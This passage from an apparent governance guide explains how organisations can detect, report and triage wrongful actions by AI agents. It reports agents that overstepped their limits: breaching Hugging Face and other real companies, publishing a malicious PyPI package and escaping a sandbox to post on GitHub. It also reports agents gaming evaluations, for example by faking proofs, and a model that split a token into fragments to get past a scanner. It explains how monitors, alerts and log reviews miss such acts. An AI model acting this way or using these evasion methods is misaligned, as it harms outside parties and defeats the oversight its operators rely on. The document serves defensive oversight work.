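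Both figures are less reliable than they look. A result of 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true recall of about 43% to 82%, and auditors can plant only the kinds of illegal fee they think of. The coverage figure would also mislead directors if the unexamined 30% were all accounts from a business the lender had bought, which had its own old fee table, because those accounts might contain every illegal fee and the software would find none of them.

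A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so organisations also need to know its precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

### Automated review of actions and reasoning

The simplest automated monitors apply fixed rules, such as flagging a second payment on the same invoice. Others use a second AI model to read the record of what an agent did, often including the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand, and score it for signs of wrongdoing.

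OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents in this way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported the results that the company gave in March 2026, which covered five months and tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read each one. These alerts went to teams responsible for safety oversight and security incidents. Many came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the number of spontaneous cases was lower. No conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

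The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report conspicuous interactions, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to flag, and the comparison cannot show what both missed.

Coverage was a bigger problem than recall. OpenAI says that it was monitoring "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use before July 2026, but that its monitors did not run on the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. The monitors' recall therefore made no difference in those evaluations.

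OpenAI later tested its monitors on the records and concluded that the system it had in place by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were open about what they were doing. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors catch more of this sort of behaviour. If the August system included those improvements, the test overstates what a monitor would have caught in July.

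A page is also useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's responders had already received one warning, on 27 June, and let the run continue. Under the new rules in its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

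#### Harmless steps that add up

Many monitors check one action at a time, so they can miss an agent that breaks a rule through a series of actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token in the model's first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the token. The model's reasoning and its comments to the user both stated that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

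After incidents like this, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It timed out before it ran, and a stricter grader might have rated it more severe. The test also used only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

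Sending the alert to the user makes sense for small matters, because the user knows what the task was. But the user also wants the task finished, so a copy should go to someone else. For example, the purchasing manager at the furniture maker might dismiss an alert about a split payment if they were in a hurry to pay for timber.

#### What collections of incidents can support

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied", but OpenAI had not applied it to the July evaluations. In five of the 44 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, which is a good reason to have a monitor read the logs as well.

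The catalogue is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of cheating attempts, more than 100 of which had succeeded. Another 21 came from Anthropic's public system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more.

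The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. To find out what the monitor missed, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating. Other organisations could do the same at little cost.

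#### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

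A recall figure measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's. The lender should repeat its test with planted fees every quarter and whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also rely more on records that the agent doesn't write, such as account balances. However, none of the falsification attempts that OpenAI observed in the July incident changed the logs that its monitors read.

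### Ordinary security alerts

Most organisations already have security software that looks for unusual traffic, failed logins and overloaded servers. This software doesn't need access to an agent's reasoning, so it can monitor an agent even when the supplier reveals very little about how the agent works.

Side effects of the agents' activity, such as network scanning, set off OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026. OpenAI has described no alert that the message board itself set off during the 46 days after its first message. The agents were writing files to a server using a password OpenAI had given them, which would have looked like normal use.

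AISI had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It had set up a test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. A model taking the test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert, and no damage followed. A less persistent model might have cheated without touching anything that security software monitors.

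An alert can arrive within seconds of the unusual event and still leave the agent plenty of time to act before anyone stops it. OpenAI's alert of 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys.

OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. They suit agents well because they work even when the agent's access is valid. The furniture maker could add a fictitious supplier with its own bank account to its list, and investigate any payment to it.

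### Going back to old logs

Anthropic found three incidents by searching records it already had. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On the first day it found suspicious records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs.

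In each case the model's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.
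- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

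Anthropic argues that these breaches were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had false information about where they were. This is a fair point about the cause, but the three companies were still breached.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months before a two-day search found it. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner. AISI drew the same lesson from an incident in its own testing, in which agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and added real-time monitoring before resuming them.

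A search of old logs depends on knowing what to look for. Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the internet, because that had just happened at OpenAI. The same search would probably have missed a model that stayed inside its test environment and falsified its results. A sensible routine is to search the logs again whenever another organisation reports a new kind of incident.

Companies also need to have kept the logs. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* recommends keeping logs for longer than it takes to discover incidents, and points out that many companies keep them for less than three months. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the April records by the end of May. If it searched in July, it would have found nothing from April and might have felt reassured.

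OpenAI also used AI to review its records of millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the July model. The earliest file it found that an agent had written to the package server dated from 20 April, three weeks before the first message. OpenAI does not explain what the file was for, so it may have been harmless.

### People reading a sample

A person who reads a whole record can notice a kind of wrongful action that nobody has written a rule for. But people read slowly, and serious cases may be very rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 runs. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

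A random 20% sample would have contained about 28,200 runs and had a 74% chance of including at least one of the six. But the PyPI attack took place in a single run, which the sample would have had only a 20% chance of including. If an incident continues over many runs, sampling may only delay its discovery, but it can completely miss an incident confined to one run. Few organisations could pay people to read 28,200 long records anyway.

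Reviewers are more likely to find wrongful actions if they read all the records of the most dangerous actions, such as changes to a supplier's bank details, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample also gives an estimate of how much the other methods miss. Suppose a compliance officer at the lender checks 300 randomly chosen accounts that the software had passed, and finds no illegal fees. The officer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such accounts have illegal fees, but if there are 100,000 of them, that could still be nearly 1,000 customers.

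### Users

Users see the results of an agent's work, and some complain when the agent gets it wrong. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes several developers who said the model had deleted their files and databases without permission. This is weak evidence about what happened in each case, but users quickly notice a missing database.

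Most dissatisfied users never file a report. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, then to examine whether something ChatGPT had done might have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and received one that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept the user waiting for hours.

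The method found some problems that users did not seem to have noticed. However, it can use only conversations that their owners let OpenAI use to improve its models, and it relies on changes in a person's mood. It would be hard to apply to the furniture maker's purchasing agent, which mostly deals with invoices. The timber supplier was happy to be paid, so its reaction would not have revealed a problem.

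Customers who benefit from a wrongful action have little reason to mention it. If the lender's agents waived fees without authority, complaints would go down. When customers complain, they usually write to customer support, whose staff may refund the money and close the case without asking whether an agent broke a rule.

### Outsiders who suffer the harm

It would be a mistake to rely on those affected to notice wrongful actions. Hugging Face detected its own breach, and a moderator noticed the agents' posts on the German wiki. But two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had detected nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

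An outsider may also stop the harm without the agent's owner learning of it. PyPI's automatic security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the package from its own search of the logs, and then told PyPI. An outsider who investigates may find only a stolen credential or a rented server, and not know whom to contact.

A lack of complaints from outsiders is poor evidence that an organisation's agents are behaving well, because outsiders sometimes welcome an action without knowing it was wrongful. OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results from a public coding benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model found a hole in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.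 The participants found the post useful and had no way of knowing that the model had broken its instructions.

### What a company that buys its AI can see

A buyer can examine the payments, emails, changed files and logins on its own systems, but it depends on the supplier for any monitoring of the model's reasoning.

Some suppliers have started to offer monitoring for wrongful actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a service that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents. It checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, for example when the agent transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The service's coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model.

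| How the software connects | Does the service monitor it? | Can the service stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with any of three features that let OpenAI follow a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without those features | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

An API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another. A programmer may have chosen between these options years ago for convenience, and the company's managers may not know that anyone made a choice. A director could reasonably ask which row of the table applies.

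Customers have to subscribe to alerts separately for each project. Each alert contains only an identifying number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the details. These include a category and a short reason, but no transcript. The reason can be blank, including for customers who have arranged for OpenAI to store nothing. A company that chose this option for privacy may therefore get less help when something goes wrong, and needs good records of its own.

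The review happens during or after the agent's work, so money may have left the account before anyone gets an alert. Even a notice that the service has paused a request doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can flag legitimate work and miss problems, so a quarter without alerts doesn't prove that nothing happened. It also warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

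This service would probably not have caught the split timber invoice, because two payments of $9,200 to an approved supplier don't look much like a leak of sensitive data or a destructive change. The monthly check of the bank statement is a better safeguard here, and it takes an accountant perhaps an hour.

The alerts may also go to the wrong person. By default they would probably go to whoever set up the project, and at the furniture maker that could be the employee who typed in the $10,000 limit. If the furniture maker had bought a finished purchasing product from a software firm, the project would belong to that firm, which would receive the alerts. The furniture maker would hear about them only if the firm chose to pass them on or the contract required it.

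### Who should own the monitor

Somebody has to decide what a monitor covers, how suspicious an action must be to trigger an alert, and when to close an alert. If the team that builds the AI system makes these decisions, it can relax a check that keeps interrupting its work. OpenAI made the first version of its whole-session monitor deliberately cautious, and has since adjusted it to cause fewer needless interruptions. Such adjustments are necessary because staff soon ignore a monitor that is usually wrong. But the people whose work the monitor interrupts shouldn't judge whether it still catches enough wrongful actions.

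A team other than the builders should therefore own the monitor. In a large company this could be the security or compliance department, and at the furniture maker it could be the finance director's staff. The builders should still receive the alerts, since they can often explain them quickly and will have to make any repairs. But they should need the owner's agreement to close a serious alert, reduce coverage or raise the alert threshold. OpenAI's new system for severe alerts partly follows this pattern, since it pages security engineers as well as researchers.

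The owner also needs the authority to stop the agent. Otherwise, a compliance officer who receives an alert on a Saturday has to find an engineer willing to switch off their own system.

Like an internal auditor, the monitor's owner will know less about the system than its builders do, and may confuse attacks and routine cheating. An engineer on loan from the builders' team could help, but shouldn't decide on alerts about systems they helped build.

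## Setting up channels for people to report

People sometimes see a wrongful action that no monitor has flagged. The furniture maker's clerk saw one, but nobody read the clerk's note for 13 days. To learn of these actions sooner, the company has to give people somewhere to report them and some reason to think that reporting is worth the trouble.

### Why an ordinary hotline can miss AI conduct

Company hotlines mostly exist for reporting people. The form has a space for the name of the person responsible, and the guidance lists offences such as fraud and harassment. A clerk who notices that an AI agent has made a double payment has nobody to name. The purchasing manager did not approve the payments and the employee who configured the agent did not make them, so accusing either would feel unfair. The clerk might also take the double payment for a computer fault and tell the IT help desk, which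 would close the ticket once the payment form worked.

The clerk also doesn't know that the agent broke a rule, because the $10,000 limit is in the agent's instructions, which few people have read. People who see a colleague pocketing cash know that it is theft, but when they look at an agent's work, they often see only that something is odd.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, treats misconduct as something that staff, suppliers and partners do. (Its definition of personnel includes "agents", but this almost certainly means people acting for the company.) Its examples of misconduct include bypassing access controls and creating or using alternative communication channels without authorisation. OpenAI's AI agents did both that spring. The policy puts unsafe behaviour by a model under a separate heading, AI safety concerns, which OpenAI would rather staff raised in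 ordinary discussions at work. The team that saw the message board in late May could therefore have followed the policy by mentioning it in a research meeting.

In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, so staff now at least have a category for the behaviour they see. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), the framework covers new ways for models to act without authorisation or coordinate with one another, and OpenAI published six reports with it.

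A form for reporting AI conduct can leave out the question of who did it. It can ask what the person saw and when, which system or account was involved, whether it is still happening, and where there might be a record. The clerk could have written: "Two payments of $9,200 on 2 March for one timber invoice of $18,400. Both came from the purchasing system. I don't know if it has happened before. See bank statement." This report takes two minutes to write and would have let a compliance officer start investigating the same day.

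### Choices in designing a channel

The simplest rule is that anyone may report. A temporary bookkeeper, the contractor who maintains the bank connection or a supplier with a puzzling remittance slip could notice something that permanent staff miss. The lender should also take reports from its borrowers, and tell customer support to pass on any complaint about something an agent did, even if support has already refunded the money.

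People should be able to report anything an AI system did that seems wrong or that they cannot explain. Many reports will describe harmless oddities, and sorting them takes work, but otherwise staff who haven't read the rules would have to decide whether one was broken before reporting.

Reports should go to someone who did not build, choose or configure the system. At the furniture maker, they go to the compliance officer, or to the chair of the audit committee if they concern senior officers. The investigator should meet the same condition, even if they need an engineer's help to read the logs.

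People may need anonymity to report an AI system even when they aren't accusing a person. An engineer who reports the team's own agent is still criticising colleagues and perhaps threatening a launch. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small firm, where only one clerk may handle timber invoices and a report about them could identify that clerk. An investigator also can't question an anonymous reporter without a way to contact them. Software that lets the two exchange messages without revealing the reporter's name solves most of this problem.

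People who report a concern should get a quick acknowledgement, an update on a fixed date and an account of the outcome. Someone who hears nothing will probably assume that nothing was done and not report what they notice next. Even an innocent explanation, such as "the supplier had agreed to instalments", is useful because it teaches the person what to look for.

Nearly every company forbids retaliation, but few describe how they would notice it. Under OpenAI's policy, the company may contact people 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, such as harassment, to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. But a poor appraisal or a missed promotion can come much later. The lender's human resources department could compare each reporter's pay, rating and duties with those of colleagues after six and twelve months, and send the result to the risk committee. This works only if the company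 knows the reporter's name, so it would not protect people who report anonymously.

Some reports should go to a director automatically, for instance any that accuses a senior officer or describes a continuing breach of law. For the rest, a quarterly list to the board is a reasonable minimum.

### What SB 53 requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes several of these choices legal duties. It applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports.

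The process is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must give the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

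SB 53 protects employees who report either a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or a breach of the law's transparency rules. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) objects that the law protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, but that threshold applies only to the first kind of report. The transparency rules require a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so an employee can report a breach of the framework without predicting a catastrophe. How much an employee can report this way depends on what the company promised in its framework.

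The definition of a covered employee is a more serious limit. OpenAI's on-call responders would probably qualify, but a researcher who trained models and happened to see the message board might not, and a contractor would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Employees who aren't covered can still rely on California's general law, which protects reports of legal violations.

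The quarterly rule is also slow. If an employee had reported the message board on 26 May, just after a quarterly report went out, the directors might not have read about it until late August, six weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The act is stronger on retaliation. It protects covered employees who report to a manager, an authorised colleague, California's attorney general or a federal authority. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Developers must also inform covered employees of these rights, either by a permanent notice at work or in writing every year.

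### Other American and European protection

According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Its general labour law also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, mainly covers what developers must publish and report, so an employee there would rely mostly on the general labour law.

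No federal law protects AI workers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nothing illegal has happened, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial whistleblower law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

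The European Union's whistleblower directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and colleagues who help somebody report. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have internal reporting channels. However, it covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, so it might protect a lender's clerk who reported an illegal fee but probably not a clerk who reported a split timber invoice.

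Insiders can also report breaches of the EU AI Act directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. EU Reporter's *Commission launches whistleblower tool for AI Act* describes an encrypted channel that accepts reports in any official EU language and any relevant format, and allows secure follow-up. The Commission opened the channel before the law protected its users against retaliation. That protection was to apply only from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

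### What companies have put in their policies

OpenAI has run an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Under the January policy, everyone who works for the company, including contractors, can use the line, which OpenAI's Compliance team manages. In a footnote, OpenAI asks contractors to tell their own employer first if a concern about misconduct doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. A contractor who saw an AI agent misbehave might read that as an instruction to tell a staffing firm first.

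If a report is classed as misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, gathers documents and interviews people, and may tell the board's Audit Committee. If it is classed as an AI safety concern, Compliance consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right decision makers have decided, or are deciding, with enough information. Compliance can then escalate the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this second process is not a formal investigation.

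That question suits a dispute about whether to launch a product better than it suits a wrongful action that nobody decided on. Still, anyone who had asked it about the message board in late May would soon have found that the people who handle incidents knew nothing about the message board.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to raise concerns at AI companies, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published, and finds that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 critical ones. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notices. It also doesn't give a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, or a way for a dissatisfied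 reporter to appeal to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of this without writing it down.

AIWI also praises the policy's deadlines, but these appear only in the part about misconduct.

| Rules | First reply to the reporter | Later news | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No deadline | Every month | At least every quarter |
| EU directive | Within 7 days | Within 3 months of the first reply | No rule |
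| OpenAI, misconduct | Within 2 business days, as an aim | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | If the allegations are serious enough |
| OpenAI, AI safety concerns | No deadline | When the review ends | If Compliance and the experts think it appropriate |

An employee who reports a colleague for bypassing an access control can expect an answer within the week, but there is no deadline for answering a report that a model did the same.

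Other companies have published less about their reporting channels. Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The October 2024 version let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves training and deployment, and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Because the channel is for breaches of safety commitments, it would not cover an AI agent that overpaid a supplier.

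In January 2026 AIWI found no published whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so an engineer considering a job at one of them could not compare its terms with those of other companies. All three may well have internal policies, and SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to have a reporting channel.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

No AI company appears to have published figures on how many of its staff know about its reporting channel, use it or trust it, so the evidence is indirect. We know that some OpenAI employees report agents' odd behaviour because the company has compared such reports with its monitor's alerts. But the two employees who worried about weak monitoring emailed top executives. They may have thought a hotline was the wrong place for a disagreement about resources, or doubted it would help.

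The evidence on trust is mostly discouraging, though all of it comes from disputes. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

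The dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have had more effect on people still at the company. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, which they deny. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), one says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, and another says he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch co-leads AIWI and is hardly neutral, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish. But colleagues have to judge from what they can see, and some will conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

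AIWI advises people to consult a lawyer before reporting a serious matter internally. It cites research on retaliation cases brought against companies under federal law, in which more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. The advice is sound, but the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If 95 people report internally and 5 externally, and a fifth of each group suffers retaliation, internal reporters account for 19 of the 20 cases even though everyone ran the same risk.

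A company can find out at little cost whether its employees know where to report wrongful actions by AI systems. Internal auditors at the lender could ask 50 randomly chosen employees where they would report an AI agent that had overcharged a customer, and count how many name a channel that exists. The auditors could follow up with an anonymous survey on whether employees would use that channel.

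### AI systems as reporters

AI agents often see more of a company's daily work than any employee does, and some work alongside agents that break rules. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give agents an internal reporting channel and train them to use it. In its main example, an agent working on training software discovers that someone has given an outside account access to unreleased models. It traces the change to its own user, who has also switched off the security alerts. The agent sends its evidence to the channel because telling the user would alert the person responsible.

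Under the draft instructions, the model should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether a person would have context that the model lacks, and whether investigating would alert the wrongdoer. For example, if the model notices that someone has removed three safety tests, it should first check the records. If they show that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, the model does not file a report.

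According to the proposal, the channel is likely to be most useful against human misconduct, because people can inspect and correct a misaligned AI directly. This underestimates how hard it is to find out that an AI is misaligned. OpenAI could have inspected its agents at any time from May onwards, but the people who would have ordered an inspection did not know there was a reason to. About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and a report from just one of them to a responsible person might have been enough to prompt an inspection.

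Some AI agents may be willing to report wrongdoing by other agents. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. One found a loophole and cheating spread, until the group had "solved" 34 very hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating. They checked the fake proofs, warned others and complained to the organisers, and in the end outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. When they got no support, they filed complaints through a tool meant for reporting software bugs. Agents in a company's own systems may behave differently, but with an official channel they would at least not have to improvise one.

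Developers are cautious about letting AI models report wrongdoing. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, but allows it to use a channel that someone with the authority has designated. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes whistleblowing by the model as unintended. Anthropic had seen it only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic recommends against giving these models powerful tools where they might see what looks like evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing. A company could hardly follow that advice while using an agent that reads its accounts. In its published rules, OpenAI asks its models to disclose side effects of their own work, such as deleted files, which is different from reporting somebody else.

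False alarms are the most practical objection. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of them involves real misconduct, and agents wrongly report 1% of the rest. The compliance team would receive about 100 false reports for every true one. Under the proposal, the company would measure how reliable the reports are and act on them sparingly until their reliability improves. Requiring agents to check the records before reporting, as in the example of the removed tests, should also help.

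Privacy is a harder problem because agents read messages and files in bulk, and employees who know that an agent may report them could stop writing frankly. The proposal's response is that an agent sees only what its permissions allow, and that AI companies already plan much more extensive monitoring. The first point is a good reason to restrict permissions. The second is weaker, because other monitoring will not make employees who dislike being watched mind the agent less.

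People could also manipulate the channel. Someone might plant false evidence so that an agent accuses a rival, or a company might sabotage a channel it finds inconvenient. A private workspace where an agent records suspicions about its user could also give a misaligned agent a place to scheme. Under the proposal, monitors and the people who review reports could read these workspaces, which addresses the risk of scheming better than the risk of planted evidence. Reviewers should treat an agent's report as a lead and confirm it from records that neither the agent nor its user can edit.

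Agents can already report to outsiders. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers two hotlines that appeared in September for AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, built one for agents that can only fetch web pages. The agent puts its message into the web address it requests, much as OpenAI's agents did when they wrote on the German wiki. The other hotline also accepts reports from people.

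An organisation should think carefully before it lets its agents report to outside websites. An agent that sends company information to one without permission has gone beyond its task, so the report is itself a wrongful action, however good the reason. An internal address that every agent may write to, and that the monitor's owner reads, gives most of the benefit without leaking company information.

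### A public channel for everyone else

Outsiders often cannot tell where to report a problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues spoke to did not know of the existing options.

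Their remedy, Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Anyone can use its website to report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system, and reporters can remain anonymous. The form has six required fields and can show up to about 30 where relevant. The site then suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. FLARE-AI does not accept child sexual abuse material, because possessing it may itself be a crime. The form asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if so, directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

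One participating body is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled reports of software flaws. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's experts review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company. This coordination matters when dozens of products use the same flawed model.

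FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the reporter could download the report and send it on. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such schemes have to cope with a great many minor reports and need credible organisations behind them. A bill introduced in Congress in June would have a federal standards agency maintain a central database of AI flaws.

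The moderator of the German wiki, who spent June deleting agents' posts, might have used such a site if it had opened a month earlier. Names like "OpenAIResearcher" hinted at where to send the report, and an incident database would have had a dated record of the posts long before September.

FLARE-AI sends reports mainly to model developers and groups that track model flaws. If a lender's AI agents overcharge a borrower, the borrower needs to reach the lender, because the fault may lie in a fee table that the model's developer has never seen. The lender should therefore print its own reporting address on every statement its agents send.

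## Sorting reports and deciding who must be told

A borrower's letter to the lender or a clerk's note at the furniture maker helps only if somebody reads it, works out how serious it is and tells the right people. Triage means sorting reports by severity and deciding who handles each one. The person doing it has to decide quickly and knows very little about the case, as in emergency medicine, where the word comes from.

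### From report to decision

Suppose the furniture maker's clerk had sent the compliance officer a proper report on 11 March about the two payments of $9,200. The officer would enter it in a register with the date and time it arrived. Every other report goes into the same register, whether it comes from the hotline, the bank, a supplier or a monitor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, describes an incident plan that similarly draws on automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators and the press. An alert from a monitor is only a report at this stage. OpenAI tells customers of its monitoring service that a flag doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

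The officer then sets a severity level by answering a few questions, which takes an hour at most. Is it still happening? Has it happened before? Could it have broken a law or hurt anyone outside the company? Did the agent get round a control? If an answer is unknown, the officer should assume the worse one until somebody has checked. The officer can work out later why the agent did it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria for sorting AI incidents, partly because people can rarely determine it during triage.

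Each case needs one named owner from outside the team that built the AI system. That person keeps the case until it closes or someone else agrees to take it. Otherwise, as at Cruise, everyone can assume a colleague is dealing with it.

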